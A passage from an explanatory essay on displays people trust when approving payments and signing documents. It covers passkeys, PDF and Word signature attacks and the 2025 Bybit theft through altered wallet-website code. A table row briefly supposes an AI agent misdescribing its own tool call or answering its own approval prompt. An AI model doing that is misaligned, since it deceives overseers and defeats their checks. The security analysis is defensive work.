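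A trusted display also protects people receiving money. Malware can replace the owner's address on the laptop screen, so that she sends a client the thief's address instead of her own. She can prevent this by having the wallet display her address and comparing it with the one on the laptop before she passes it on. Sending a small test payment first is a less reliable check because, as Ledger points out, malware can leave the test alone and change the address in the second, larger payment.

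### What a passkey signs and what it shows

A passkey is a key pair that signs a person in to a website in place of a password, using a web standard called WebAuthn. The site sends a random number, called the challenge, and the browser combines it with the site's address and computes a digest. The authenticator, which may be a phone, a chip in the laptop or a USB key, asks for a fingerprint, a PIN or a touch, then signs the digest together with some data of its own. Because the signed data includes the site's address, the real bank's site rejects a signature obtained by a fake one.

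Suppose a bank puts a digest of a customer's 480-euro payment to a plumber into the challenge. The signature is bound to that payment, but the customer gets the same fingerprint prompt whether the payment sends 480 euros to the plumber or 2,480 euros to a thief. Most USB keys don't have a screen. cnlab's *Secure Payment Confirmation*, a set of slides from a Swiss security company, notes that users don't know in detail what they are confirming, and that someone could misuse a payment confirmation as a login or a login as a payment confirmation. The first version of WebAuthn included an optional extension for showing transaction text on the authenticator, but browsers didn't support it and the next version dropped it.

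A bank can show the payment on its own web page beside the passkey prompt. In *Dynamic Linking with Passkeys*, Delitz (2024), who writes for a company that sells passkey software, counts this as a way to meet the European rule that ties each authentication code to an amount and payee. The method is sound if the bank stores each challenge with one payment order, but the customer still reads the payment details on an ordinary web page.

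W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft web standard, moves the display from the page to the browser. When a customer pays in a web shop, the browser shows her the payee, the amount and the card or account, and adds the same details to the data that the authenticator signs. The shop can start this process on the bank's behalf if the bank allowed it when registering the passkey. The bank checks the signed details before it pays. It should compare them with the order it holds, because the shop's page supplied them.

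According to W3C, a malicious site, or a malicious script on an honest site, can't bypass this display. That is an improvement over the page's own text. But the browser still draws the dialog and assembles the data to be signed, so malware like URLzone, working inside the browser, could display one payment and have the authenticator sign another. According to the draft, banks already trust browsers enough for payments. Many passkeys now sync across all of a customer's devices, so the draft also adds a second key that never leaves one device. This key gives the bank better evidence that the customer has a particular device in hand, but it doesn't change what she sees.

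W3C requires two independent implementations before the draft can advance. Delitz reports that only Chrome and Edge support it, and both are built on the same open-source browser, Chromium. The third version of WebAuthn itself, by contrast, became a finished standard in August 2026 (PPC Land, *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*).

### How a separate screen can still mislead

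A second device helps only if it generates the text it displays from the data it signs or from data it receives securely from the bank. Suppose software on a laptop sends a phone app the sentence "Pay 480 euros to the plumber" and a digest to sign, and the app displays the sentence. Malware on the laptop can send the same sentence with the digest of a thief's order. Even if the phone is secure, it will then show the payment to the plumber while signing the thief's order. A designer can test for this by changing the order on the laptop but not the description. The device should then show the changed order or refuse to sign.

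Small screens also make addresses hard to check. An Ethereum address has 40 hexadecimal digits, each with 16 possible values, and a wallet with a two-line screen may have to spread it over several pages. Many owners check only the first and last four digits. This gives very little protection, because an attacker needs only about 16<sup>8</sup>, or 4.3 billion, attempts on average to find an address that matches those eight digits, and a graphics card can do that in minutes. Matching all 40 would take 16<sup>40</sup> attempts, far beyond any computer.

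An attacker can also tamper with a device before the owner receives it. In 2023 the security company Kaspersky examined a counterfeit hardware wallet whose altered software gave the owner one of 20 recovery phrases chosen in advance. A recovery phrase is the list of words from which a wallet can rebuild its key, so the criminals could empty the wallet at any time without falsifying a transaction on the screen. Buying directly from the manufacturer and checking that the device is genuine both reduce this risk, although Rashid's altered wallet passed such a check.

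The table below assumes that the text itself describes the action correctly. "Cheapest" means the least extra equipment.

| Threat | Cheapest adequate display | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A web page or script misstates a payment | A dialog drawn by the browser, as in Secure Payment Confirmation | Malware in the browser or operating system; limited browser support |
| An ordinary program covers or answers a prompt | The operating system's secure desktop, plus the secure attention key if the prompt asks for a password | Malware in the kernel; users who accept an imitation |
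| An AI agent misdescribes its own tool call but can't modify the runtime | A prompt that the runtime builds from the tool call | An agent that gains access to the runtime or can answer the prompt |
| Malware controls the laptop used for banking | A card reader or USB device with its own screen | Customers who don't compare the account number; payments the device fails to recognize |
| Malware controls the phone used for both payment and approval | Protected Confirmation if the phone and bank support it, otherwise a separate card reader | Few supported phones; a fallback that malware can trigger |
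| Malware controls the computer used with a cryptocurrency wallet | A hardware wallet that derives its text from the bytes it signs | Long addresses on small screens; transactions it can't describe |
| Someone tampers with the wallet before delivery | A wallet whose secure element drives the screen, bought from the manufacturer | Flaws in the chip or its software; dependence on the manufacturer |

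## Signing documents that look different to different readers

A document can mislead its signer even if her computer, screen and signing key are all sound. Suppose the plumber emails the customer a contract for a new boiler at 4,800 euros. She reads it on a laptop without malware, signs it digitally and sends it back. In a later dispute, a judge opens the same file and reads 8,400 euros, and the judge's software reports a valid signature.

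Here the attacker writes the document and doesn't need access to the signer's laptop. He exploits whatever affects the displayed page besides the signed bytes. Let *O* be the signed bytes, *u* anything added to the file after signing, and *p* the circumstances in which someone opens it, such as the date, the installed fonts and the contents of linked files. A viewing program *V* displays *V*(*O*, *u*, *p*), but the signature fixes only *O*.

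### What can change the page

The most obvious reason a document can look different to different readers is active content, such as small programs or formulas stored in the document that word processors, spreadsheets and PDF viewers can run. A formula can display one price until the 15th of the month and another from the 16th. Slides by security researchers, hosted by the PDF Association (2022), list JavaScript, audio, video and 3D models among the things a PDF can contain.

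Other documents load part of their content from elsewhere. If the contract includes a table from the plumber's website, he can edit that table at any time. Less obviously, fonts can also come from outside the document. A document stores the price as character codes, and the font supplies a shape for each code. If the file only names a font, each computer uses its own copy or a substitute, and a doctored font can draw an 8 where the text contains a 4. Viewer settings can also change what a reader sees, as in Švéda's example of hidden annotations.

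PDF also lets people add to a file after somebody has signed it. A program appends new objects to the end of the file, and viewers use the latest version of each object. The signature covers the file only as it stood at signing, so it remains mathematically valid after an addition. This is needed when two parties sign a contract in turn, because the second signature is itself an addition and must not invalidate the first.

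A document can look different to different readers even without an attacker. Kuchta and colleagues examined 230,000 PDF files and found that 13.5% rendered improperly (cited in Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann, 2021, *Shadow Attacks*).

### Office files that changed after signing

Kain, Smith and Asokan (2002), in *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents*, studied the problem because Dartmouth College was considering digital signatures for expense claims and timestamped homework. They imagined an employee whose claim shows small amounts to the manager who signs it and larger ones to the office that pays it. A student could submit a file that loads its text from a website, get it timestamped before the deadline, and keep editing the text afterwards.

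Researchers have built documents whose displayed content changes, using Word, Excel, PDF and HTML email. Some changed with the date, others with the reader's operating system, a mouse movement or the contents of a remote file. If the change depends on the date, the signed file contains both versions, so an expert investigating it can find the second one. If it depends on a remote file, the signed file contains only a link, and the author can decide on the text after getting the signature.

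Most of the signing products tested did badly. PGP and CertainSend sign any file without regard to its contents, and the Word, Excel and PDF attacks all worked against them. Outlook's built-in signatures failed on the HTML emails. Assured Office, which added signing buttons to Word and Excel, failed on every document from either program because it checked the signature as the file opened and the content changed afterwards. Silanis's ApproveIt blocked most of the changes, but not those made by macros. A date-dependent figure usually got past Adobe Acrobat's visible signatures, while Acrobat's invisible signatures made changes easy to notice.

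This exploration covered a handful of products, and several of the tricks set off warnings or required the reader to allow macros. The results still stopped the university from deploying the system. PDF viewers have since dealt with the cruder tricks. By 2021, Mainka and colleagues considered scripts and external content trivial attacks because every viewer they had observed warned about them.

### One file that is valid as two types

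The same file can be valid in two formats, because many programs read the parts they recognize and ignore the rest. A computer usually chooses which program opens a file by the ending of its name, such as .pdf or .tif, and a signature over the contents doesn't cover the name. The customer could sign the boiler contract as a PDF, and the plumber could then rename it so that the judge's computer opens a picture with other terms.

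Mainka and colleagues report that Buccafurri, Lax and Caminiti studied such files and included them in their 2015 survey of weaknesses in document signing. In 2012, Popescu had described a file that was both a PDF and a TIFF image. The attack works only if the two readers open the file with different programs. A signing program can easily prevent the attack by including the file type in the signed data, as long as the verifier's software refuses to open the file as any other type.

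### The Bochum studies of signed PDFs

Mladenov, Mainka and colleagues (2019) at Ruhr University Bochum tested PDF signatures on a much larger scale in *1 Trillion Dollar Refund*. They started from a PDF that somebody else had signed, such as an Amazon invoice, and tried to change the text while the viewer still reported a valid signature. They succeeded with 21 of 22 desktop viewers. The exception was a version of Adobe Reader for Linux released in 2013. They also tried eight online services that check signatures. Six accepted altered documents, one did not, and they could not evaluate the last.

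These attacks made a viewer check one set of bytes and display another. A signed PDF records which bytes the signature covers. The most successful attack moved those bytes elsewhere in the file and put new content in their place, and it worked on 17 viewers. Eleven viewers did not recognize a malformed addition as a change, and four accepted a signature with missing data as valid instead of treating it as an error. According to Mladenov and colleagues, the attacks worked because the PDF standard prescribed no procedure for checking a signature and because viewers tolerated malformed files. Both explanations are convincing, and the makers could fix their viewers without changing the PDF format.

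The second study's shadow attacks were harder to fix because the files comply with the standard. The attacker writes the document and includes two sets of content, one hidden. The signer reviews what she can see and signs. The attacker then appends a small addition that changes what appears but is of a kind that viewing software treats as harmless. In one example, the signer approves a donation form with UNICEF's bank details, and the next reader sees the attacker's details under the same valid signature. The hidden content was in the file from the start, so the signature covers it. Signing every byte of a file therefore doesn't protect the signer if a later addition can change which of those bytes are displayed.

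Mainka and colleagues tested 29 viewers, and 16 failed outright, including Adobe Acrobat Reader and Foxit Reader. Another ten showed the same warning for a forbidden change as for a legitimate one, such as a second signature, so users couldn't tell them apart. The three that resisted, all on macOS, reported the signature as invalid after any addition.

A third study, *Breaking the Specification* (Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues, 2021), examined certified PDFs, in which the first signer specifies what others may change later. She can forbid all changes, allow people to fill in forms and sign, or allow comments as well. The study showed that someone could cover the certified text with a permitted item, making 100 dollars appear as 100,000, for example. This worked with comments in 15 of 26 programs and with signature fields in eight. When the researchers also exploited faults in individual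 programs, only two of the 26 withstood every attack.

### What the makers changed, and a later test of Word

After the 2019 study, viewer makers listed objects that nobody may add to a signed file. The shadow attacks got around these lists by using objects that seemed harmless, such as fonts and metadata. Several makers then changed their approach. Adobe and PDF Architect told Mainka and colleagues that they now compare the document with and without the later additions. Foxit checks whether the permissions allow each addition. LibreOffice labels a document as only partially signed whenever anything follows the signature. Comparing the two versions seems the soundest method in principle, since a list protects only against the objects its author thought of.

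Twenty-six programs were affected, counting the ten with ambiguous warnings. By 7 December 2020 their makers had fixed 15 of them. The other 11 remained open to the attacks, and five of those had received no update. Adobe, Foxit and LibreOffice also issued patches for certified documents in late 2020 and early 2021. Changing the PDF standard takes longer, and the Bochum researchers joined the PDF committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to get the attacks addressed in the next specification. They also took part through the German standards body DIN.

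Other formats had similar faults. Rohlmann, Mladenov and colleagues (2023), in *Every Signature is Broken*, tested Microsoft Office and a competitor, OnlyOffice, and found that every Office version they tried was vulnerable. A modern Word document is a bundle of separate files for the text, the styles, the fonts and the links between them. The signature covers some of these files fully, some partly and some not at all. An attacker can add a file or alter the styling after signing, and Word displays the result without distinguishing signed from unsigned content. On macOS, Office didn't check signatures at all, so an empty signature file was enough to make it display the banner saying that a signature protects the document.

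Microsoft acknowledged the flaws and paid the researchers a reward, but it decided that the flaws did not need immediate attention, though it didn't rule out fixing them later. That decision is hard to reconcile with the purpose of signing a Word contract, which is to ensure that nobody can alter it unnoticed.

### Remedies and their costs

A static format removes most of what *p* can influence. According to Kain and colleagues, Austria's signature rules permitted only formats that have an available specification and exclude "dynamic changes" and "invisibilities". PDF/A, a version of PDF for archives, forbids scripts and requires fonts to be embedded in the file. This makes files larger and prevents forms from calculating their own totals. Kain and colleagues doubted that office workers would accept such documents, and they hesitated to certify any format as inert, given how much dynamic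 behavior they found in the ones they examined. A static format also does nothing by itself about *u*, since the shadow attacks used neither scripts nor external content.

Scheibelhofer proposed preventing a document's author from controlling its appearance. A contract in his system is an XML file that holds only content, such as names, dates and prices. A schema defines which fields the contract may have, a stylesheet turns it into a page, and a trusted authority signs both. In his example, a ministry issues the schema and stylesheet for sales contracts. The plumber couldn't hide a clause in white text on a white background, because he couldn't choose the colours. The display software must also show the customer everything she is about to sign. If it can't, it must reject the document or warn her.

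The drawback is that somebody trustworthy has to write and check a stylesheet for every type of document on every kind of device. Ten types on three devices need 30 stylesheets, so the method suits standard forms much better than individually negotiated contracts. An old contract may also look different if the authority issues a new stylesheet, so the customer's signature should include a digest of the stylesheet that produced the page she read.

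Soderstrom's idea of signing the visual impression also helps against later additions, if the customer signs a picture of each page along with the file. Kain and colleagues noticed that a product from the German company Utimaco appeared to sign TIF images of documents. They expected their attacks to fail against it but could not get a copy to test. The pictures take up space, because an A4 page at 300 dots per inch has about 8.7 million pixels. Screen readers for blind people also can't read the pictures directly. The parties also have to agree that the picture prevails if it differs from the file. Otherwise the plumber can argue that the file is the real contract.

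A viewer needs to report anything added to a document after it is signed. Mladenov and colleagues proposed that a viewer accept a signature only if it covers the whole file, apart from the space that holds the signature. This rule is simple and strict, but once two people have signed, only the later signature covers the whole file, so the viewer no longer shows the earlier one as valid. If a viewer instead warns about every addition, and gives the same warning for a genuine second signature as for a changed price, people will learn to ignore the warning.

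A better viewer would open the boiler contract as the customer signed it and list any later additions separately. Adobe's viewers already let a reader open the signed version, but in the 2019 tests, four other viewers displayed the attacker's text under "View Signed Version" for some of the manipulated files. Signers can also limit what can be added. IDM's *Attacks on PDF certification, and what you can do about them* advises against permitting comments on certified documents, since very few uses require them.

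Software can also look for hidden content before anyone signs. The Bochum group's PDF-Detector finds text under a picture or a second, unused version of a page. It can't recognize the preparations for a font swap, because legitimate documents often contain several fonts. The group tested it on 26 files made with its own attack tool, so the detector's error rate on ordinary contracts is unknown.

### The approval must cover whatever determines the display

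All these attacks exploit something that affects the page but that the signature doesn't cover. An approval must therefore cover everything that determines the display. In terms of *V*(*O*, *u*, *p*), a designer has to remove each influence that could alter the meaning, or include it in what the person signs. For the boiler contract, this means leaving out scripts and links, putting the fonts inside the signed bytes, signing the file type, and keeping later additions visibly separate from the signed page. Since 2002, the W3C's standard for XML signatures has similarly recommended that when a signature records a person's consent, it should cover the data together with the stylesheets and other information that affect its presentation.

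The viewing program *V* is the hardest part to cover. Kain and colleagues report Herzberg's suggestion to sign the program along with the document, but the program depends on the operating system and its settings, and signing all of those may not be feasible. A precise specification is more practical because independent programs can then produce pages with the same meaning.

The rule also applies to payments. Suppose a bank's approval page takes the payee's name from the customer's address book. Anyone who can edit the address book can then put the name of the customer's plumber on a thief's account. The bank should bind the approval to both the displayed name and the account number, so its payee-name check can catch the mismatch.

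## The 2025 Bybit theft and blind signing

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about 1.5 billion dollars in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, after three of its executives approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. The thieves had changed the web page where the executives read the transfer, and the executives' hardware wallets signed a different transaction from the one shown. The thieves didn't break any cryptography, and investigators found no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself.

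### How a multisignature wallet works

A multisignature wallet requires signatures from several private keys, so a thief who gets only one can't spend the money. On Ethereum, such a wallet is a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds funds and releases them only under the conditions in its code. Bybit's contract required at least three signatures. It was a cold wallet, one whose keys are kept offline, and Bybit moved money from it to a "hot" wallet for everyday use.

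Bybit used a free product called Safe, which consists of the contract and Safe{Wallet}, a website for operating it. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes the usual routine. One signer enters a transfer on the website and signs it. The website uploads the transaction and the signature to Safe's server, which shows them to the other signers as a pending request. Once there are enough signatures, anyone can submit them to the contract, which checks them and carries out the transaction.

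Each signer therefore has two chances to see what he is approving, first on the website and then on his hardware wallet, whose screen a compromised website can't change.

### From a developer's laptop to Bybit's signers

Safe investigated the theft with Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. They found that the attackers had compromised a Safe developer's laptop and hijacked session tokens for Amazon's cloud service, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). A session token shows that somebody has already logged in, so the attackers could get past multi-factor authentication.

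On 19 February at 15:29 UTC, somebody replaced a JavaScript file on Safe's website with a malicious version. That time comes from a report by Verichains, one of the security companies Bybit hired, which The Daily Hodl (2025) quoted. The site kept working normally for everyone else. When Bybit's cold wallet came up for signing, as Rivas and colleagues found from the file, the added code did three things:

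1. It saved a copy of the genuine transaction.
2. It substituted the attackers' destination, instructions and type of operation, and sent the result to the signer's wallet.
3. After the signer approved, it put the genuine transaction back, with the signature for the false one attached.

The last step meant the next signer would also load a genuine-looking transfer. It also left a signature that didn't match the transaction sent with it, which Safe's server could have caught. Rivas and colleagues confirmed that the server now rejects such requests. They add that attackers who controlled the website's code could have changed the displayed text anyway.

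Bybit's next transaction from the wallet began on 21 February at 14:13 UTC. Chief executive Ben Zhou and two other executives had to approve it, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint from The New York Times. The security company CertiK says the hackers drained the wallet at 14:16. Two minutes after the theft, they erased their code from Safe's website, according to an investigation commissioned by Bybit and reported by Fortune (2025). A public web archive had already saved a copy. Zhou learned of the theft about half an hour after he signed, when his chief financial officer phoned.

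### What the signed transaction did

The wallet contract that held Bybit's money contained very little code. It stored the address of a second contract, which contained the wallet's rules, and ran the code at that address. Changing the address would therefore change the rules.

When one Ethereum contract makes an ordinary call to another, the called contract's code works on that contract's stored data, whereas in a delegatecall it works on the caller's data and can overwrite it. The attackers replaced the genuine transfer, an ordinary call, with a delegatecall to a small contract of their own. Its only function was named `transfer` and took a recipient and an amount, like a standard token transfer. The amount was zero, and the function moved no tokens. Instead, it wrote the "recipient" address over the stored address of the contract that held the rules for Bybit's wallet. From then on, the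 wallet ran the attackers' code, which could send the wallet's ether and tokens to any address.

The attackers took 401,347 ether, worth 1.12 billion dollars, and three related tokens worth about 320 million, according to The Block's *How the largest crypto exchange hack happened* (2025). These figures add up to about 1.44 billion dollars. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea and puts the total at 1.5 billion.

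Two of the three requirements for an approval were met. The authorized people approved the transaction, and the contract executed exactly the bytes their keys had signed. The third requirement was not met because the display was false, as with Schneier's rogue signing program.

### What the signers' screens showed

According to CertiK, Zhou said that the Safe page displayed a legitimate transaction while the malicious data went to his hardware wallet, a Ledger. The altered code is consistent with this account. There is much less evidence about what the hardware wallets displayed, and Rivas and colleagues could only reconstruct it.

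The executives' wallets may or may not have supported EIP-712, an Ethereum standard for signing messages with named fields. Without that support, the executives would have had to sign blind. With it, they would have seen the attackers' destination along with a long string of hexadecimal data and an operation type of 1, where an ordinary transfer has 0. A signer who knew that 1 meant delegatecall might have stopped. But Bybit had made a legitimate delegatecall for a token transfer on 14 January, so even that signer might have thought it normal.

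Blind signing was common long before the theft. Ledger describes devices that showed only "Data Present" instead of a transaction's details. In November 2024, three months before the theft, Ledger's chief technology officer described blind signing as the default in decentralized finance, where smart contracts run financial services (Guillemet (2024), in *DeFi Can’t Move Forward Without Clear Signing*). Ledger sells a remedy, but the description seems fair. If a device can't interpret a contract's instructions, its owner must either sign blind or not use the service, and people who approve unreadable requests every day have little reason to question another.

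Careful signers can also sign blind without realizing it. *What Blind Signing Actually Means* (Marc, 2026) describes someone who copies the transaction data from the Safe page into a separate decoder, sees that the decoder agrees with the page, and signs. At Bybit, the page contained the genuine transaction, so the decoder would have received that transaction too, and the signer would have learned nothing about the data being sent to his hardware wallet.

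A blind signer may not know how many signatures he has given. The security company OtterSec (2025) considered this problem on Solana, another blockchain, where a feature called a durable nonce keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely. An attacker could collect signatures and use them much later, so a signer who checks the blockchain after signing and finds nothing wrong may still have approved a theft.

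### Checks that could have exposed the substitution

| Check | When it works | What it would have shown or stopped | What the signers would have had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A readable description on the hardware wallet | Before each signature | A change to the wallet's code instead of the expected transfer | Use a device that can decode the transaction, and compare its text with the intended transfer |
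| A digest recomputed on an independent machine | Before each signature | A digest different from the one on the device | Enter the intended transfer on a second machine, compare 64 characters, and refuse to sign if any differ |
| A rule against changing the wallet's code | At execution, if the contract enforces it | The delegatecall to an unknown contract | Nothing for routine transfers, but follow a separate procedure for real upgrades |
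| A delay before a code change takes effect | Between the last signature and execution | A pending change that nobody had ordered | Have somebody watch for pending changes with independent software and cancel false ones |

The readable description requires the least work from signers but the most from everyone else, because someone has to write descriptions that wallets can use. EIP-712 alone wasn't enough. It names the fields of the outer message, but the attackers' instructions were inside one of those fields, and the standard doesn't specify how to decode them.

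### Recomputing the digest

The digest check was possible with the devices of the time, provided they displayed the digest. With *H* as the hash function, and leaving out some fixed prefixes, a Safe transaction has the digest

digest = *H*(*D*, *M*), with *M* = *H*(*to*, *value*, *H*(*data*), *operation*, …, *nonce*)

*D* identifies the wallet, and *nonce* is a counter that stops anyone from reusing the signatures. The digest covers the destination, the instructions and the type of operation, all of which the attackers changed.

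If one of the executives had typed the intended transfer into a program on a second computer, the program would have computed the digest of the genuine transaction, while his hardware wallet would have shown the digest of the attackers' version. The comparison has to include the hardware wallet because the altered page could have displayed any digest the attackers chose. The second computer also has to get its software from somewhere other than Safe's website, or it could run the same altered file. For hardware wallets that show *D* and *M* separately, the program needs to print those too.

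*Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), by Trail of Bits, a company that audits blockchain software, describes a similar routine. The signer checks the instructions on their main computer, compares the digest shown there with the one on the hardware wallet, then uses another computer to confirm that this digest and the decoded instructions match what they intend. Trail of Bits considers this secure in theory but an impossible burden. That is true for someone making several small trades a day, but an exchange about to move tens of millions of dollars can reasonably ask three executives to spend ten minutes each on it.

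### Rules and delays that don't rely on the signers' attention

Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service could have checked each transaction against a fixed policy. The attackers would have bypassed a service that only screened what Bybit sent out, because they submitted the signed transaction themselves and Safe's contract accepts a validly signed transaction from anyone. The service would have had to hold one of the required keys, or the contract itself would have had to enforce the policy.

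The policy also has to be based on what a transaction does, not only on the name of the function it calls. A rule against any function called "upgrade" would have missed the attackers' function, which was named `transfer`. A rule allowing delegatecalls only to approved contracts would have stopped it, though Bybit would have had to approve the contracts it used for its own delegatecalls. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes a similar system, in which independent signers decode the exact bytes and compare their effects with the intended withdrawal, and changes to a wallet's code go through a separate procedure.

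Safe told The Block that Bybit could have set up timelocks, which delay changes to a wallet's configuration. A delay would have helped only if someone had examined the pending change and recognized it as fraudulent, without relying on the Safe page that had just misled three people. Bybit noticed the theft quickly because the money was gone, but during a delay no money would have been missing.

### Why three signers gave little extra protection

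Requiring three signatures protects well against an attacker who must compromise each signer separately. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of infecting any one signer's laptop, independently of the others. The chance of infecting all three is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. But if all three signers use the same website, and the attacker has a 1% chance of compromising it, an attack through the website is 80 times as likely to succeed. Adding more signers who use that website doesn't lower the 1% chance.

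The attackers reached all the signers through a single file on Safe's website, but experts initially suspected other routes. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) said that the attackers appeared to have compromised several signers' devices. The Block reported that researchers and Safe considered a compromise of Safe's website unlikely. It also noted that the hackers would have had to identify every signer and infect each device without raising suspicion, which it treated as circumstantial evidence of an inside job.

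The signers could still have protected one another by checking independently. If each of the three had a 20% chance of noticing the substitution, the chance that at least one noticed would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. But when signers can't read the transaction on their devices, each signer's chance of noticing is close to zero, and so is the chance that any of them will. People may also check less carefully when they see that two colleagues have already signed.

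In *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, a forum discussion of a proposal by GCdePaula, one participant argued that the theft would surely have failed if every signer had used a different brand of hardware wallet that decoded transactions from approved contracts. The decoding would probably have mattered more than the variety of brands. Using different brands protects against a fault in one of them, but nobody has reported a faulty device at Bybit, and signers using three brands that all displayed unreadable data would still have been unable to check what they were signing.

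### WazirX, Radiant Capital and a later case

Trail of Bits groups the Bybit theft with two from 2024, the $230 million theft from the exchange WazirX in July and the $50 million theft from the lending service Radiant Capital in October. In all three, users signed a transaction different from the one they were shown.

At Radiant, a North Korean hacker posing as a former contractor sent a malicious file over Telegram, according to The Block. The file infected developers' laptops, which displayed a familiar Safe page while their Ledger and Trezor wallets signed malicious transactions. The signatures transferred ownership of the lending contracts to the thieves. Clean laptops used only for signing would have helped at Radiant but not at Bybit, where the real website served the false page. The digest check could have exposed both attacks, as long as the second computer was clean.

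The Bybit attackers used a known technique. Check Point Research says it published findings in July 2024 on attackers who manipulated legitimate transactions through Safe's protocol. The auditing company Cyfrin lists Drift Protocol, a trading platform on Solana, as a more recent victim of blind signing.

### Competing explanations

Bybit and Safe each issued a statement that was accurate about its own systems. Bybit (2025) announced that its infrastructure was intact and that access to Safe's systems had let the attacker "totally deceive" the signers. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) confirmed that the attack came through a Safe developer's machine, but stressed that outside researchers had found no vulnerabilities in Safe's contracts or source code. The statements are compatible because the attackers changed the file that the website delivered, which didn't require a flaw in the source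 code. CoinDesk (2025) noted that WazirX and its supplier, Liminal Custody, had also blamed each other.

The evidence that the attack began at the supplier is strong. Sygnia, the other company Bybit hired, traced the root cause to malicious code from Safe's infrastructure, as quoted in DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*, and Safe accepted the finding. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) instead attributes the theft to phishing of Bybit's signers, which doesn't fit these reports. The difference matters because training the executives to spot suspicious emails wouldn't have protected them from malicious code on the real website. But the same study usefully points out that auditors had reviewed the wallet's contract but not the interface where people approved its transactions.

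A person familiar with the matter told CoinDesk that the hack would have been impossible if Bybit had not signed blind. This is plausible, but "impossible" is too strong, because a signer could easily have misread even the EIP-712 fields. Blockworks reported that Zhou admitted he hadn't fully checked the transaction on his Ledger. Cyfrin's training site, Updraft, calls this the "linchpin" of the theft. That overstates the role of Zhou's attention, because if his Ledger displayed a digest or undecoded data, looking at it for longer wouldn't have helped unless he had something independent to compare it with.

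Bybit's procedure should have given him that. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) finds that Bybit had too little independent verification before approval and no real-time monitoring of its signing process. Guillemet told The New York Times that Safe suited hobbyists better than exchanges holding billions. His company sells a competing product, but Zhou himself later said that Bybit should have moved to a better system, according to heise online's *Biggest theft in history* (2025). Safe was responsible for the false page, but Bybit had let three people control well over a billion dollars through one outside website, which could be compromised like any other.

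## Turning a wallet transaction into a description a person can check

A hardware wallet receives a transaction as a string of bytes. Clear signing means showing the owner a readable description of the transaction before the wallet signs it. How much information the wallet needs to do this depends on the transaction. Even token approvals, which look simple and are among the most common transactions on Ethereum, require information that the bytes don't contain.

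Most tokens on Ethereum are entries in a smart contract that records how many units each account holds. Suppose a wallet owner wants to trade 100 units of a dollar-backed token through an exchange that is itself a smart contract. The exchange can't take her tokens without permission, so she first calls the token contract's `approve` function, which records a spender and a maximum amount. No tokens move yet, but the spender can now take tokens up to the maximum, at any time and in any number of steps, without another signature from her.

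### Decoding one approval by hand

This is the data of such a transaction, with an invented spender and spaces after every eight hexadecimal digits:

```
095ea7b3
00000000 00000000 00000000 3f5c91e2 a7084bd6 c1e95f20 b8a4d773 0c6e18b5
00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000 05f5e100
```

The first line is the function selector, which identifies the function the contract should run. It is the first four bytes of the digest of `approve(address,uint256)`, the function's name and the types of its two inputs. The second line is the spender's 40-digit address, padded with leading zeros to a fixed length of 64 digits. The third line is the amount, 5f5e100 in hexadecimal, which is 100,000,000 in decimal.

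Token contracts store amounts as whole numbers and leave the decimal point to other software. For a token with six decimals, 100,000,000 means 100 units. For a token with 18 decimals, the same number means 0.0000000001 units. The transaction is sent to the token contract's address but doesn't include the token's name or number of decimals, so the wallet has to get those from somewhere else.

If the third line is 64 f's, the amount is 2<sup>256</sup> − 1, the largest number that fits. At six decimals this is about 10<sup>71</sup> tokens, far more than will ever exist, so the spender can take all the owner's tokens of this kind, including any she receives later. Many applications ask for this allowance so that she doesn't have to send a new approval, and pay its fee, before each trade. But if the spender is a thief, or a thief finds a flaw in the exchange's contract, she can lose her whole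 balance of that token instead of 100 units.

| What the wallet can do | Screen for 100 units | Screen for the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond signing | Hexadecimal data or a blind-signing warning | The same |
| Decode the function | approve, value 100000000 | approve, value 115792… (78 digits) |
| Look up the token | Approve, 100 USDT | Approve, unlimited USDT |
| Explain the permission | Allow this exchange to take up to 100 USDT from your account | Allow this exchange to take all your USDT, including any you receive later |

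The last row is the best, as long as the screen also shows the spender's full address. "Approve, 100 USDT" is accurate, but a newcomer could mistake it for a payment of 100 USDT.

A wallet also needs a rule for when to show "unlimited". A check for the exact maximum would miss a thief who asks for one unit less. The description file for USDT, the token issued by Tether, sets the threshold at 2<sup>255</sup>, half the maximum. A request just below that would still appear as a 71-digit number of tokens. Comparing the request with the owner's balance or the token's total supply would be better, but the wallet would then need current data from the blockchain.

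### What typed messages add

If a token has a feature called Permit, its owner can also grant an allowance by signing a message instead of sending a transaction. The message specifies the spender, the amount and a deadline, and the spender can submit it later. EIP-712 applies to these messages, but not to the data of an ordinary `approve` transaction.

Under EIP-712, the application gives the wallet the values and a schema with the name and type of each field. Leaving out a fixed prefix, the wallet signs

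digest = *H*(*D*, *H*(*T*, *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub>, …)).

*D* usually covers the application's name and version, the blockchain and the contract's address, so a signature meant for one contract won't work on another. *T* is a digest of the schema, including its field names, and the *v*s are the encoded values. If a phishing site relabeled "spender" as "recipient", *T* would change, and the token contract would reject the signature because it computes the digest from its own schema.

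Ethereum Improvement Proposals' *EIP712* introduces the standard mainly as a safe way to hash structured data, while Trail of Bits describes it as a remedy for blind signing. The standard is much better at hashing data safely than at preventing blind signing. A wallet can show a field called "value" containing 100000000, but the schema doesn't specify the decimals or indicate that the "spender" will be able to withdraw money.

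Four Pillars, a cryptocurrency research firm, describes thieves who present a Permit message as a login. It cites the anti-phishing company Scam Sniffer, which counted about $83.85 million stolen from 106,106 victims of wallet phishing in 2025. In the 11 cases above $1 million, Permit and a related system called Permit2 accounted for 38% of the losses.

### Description files

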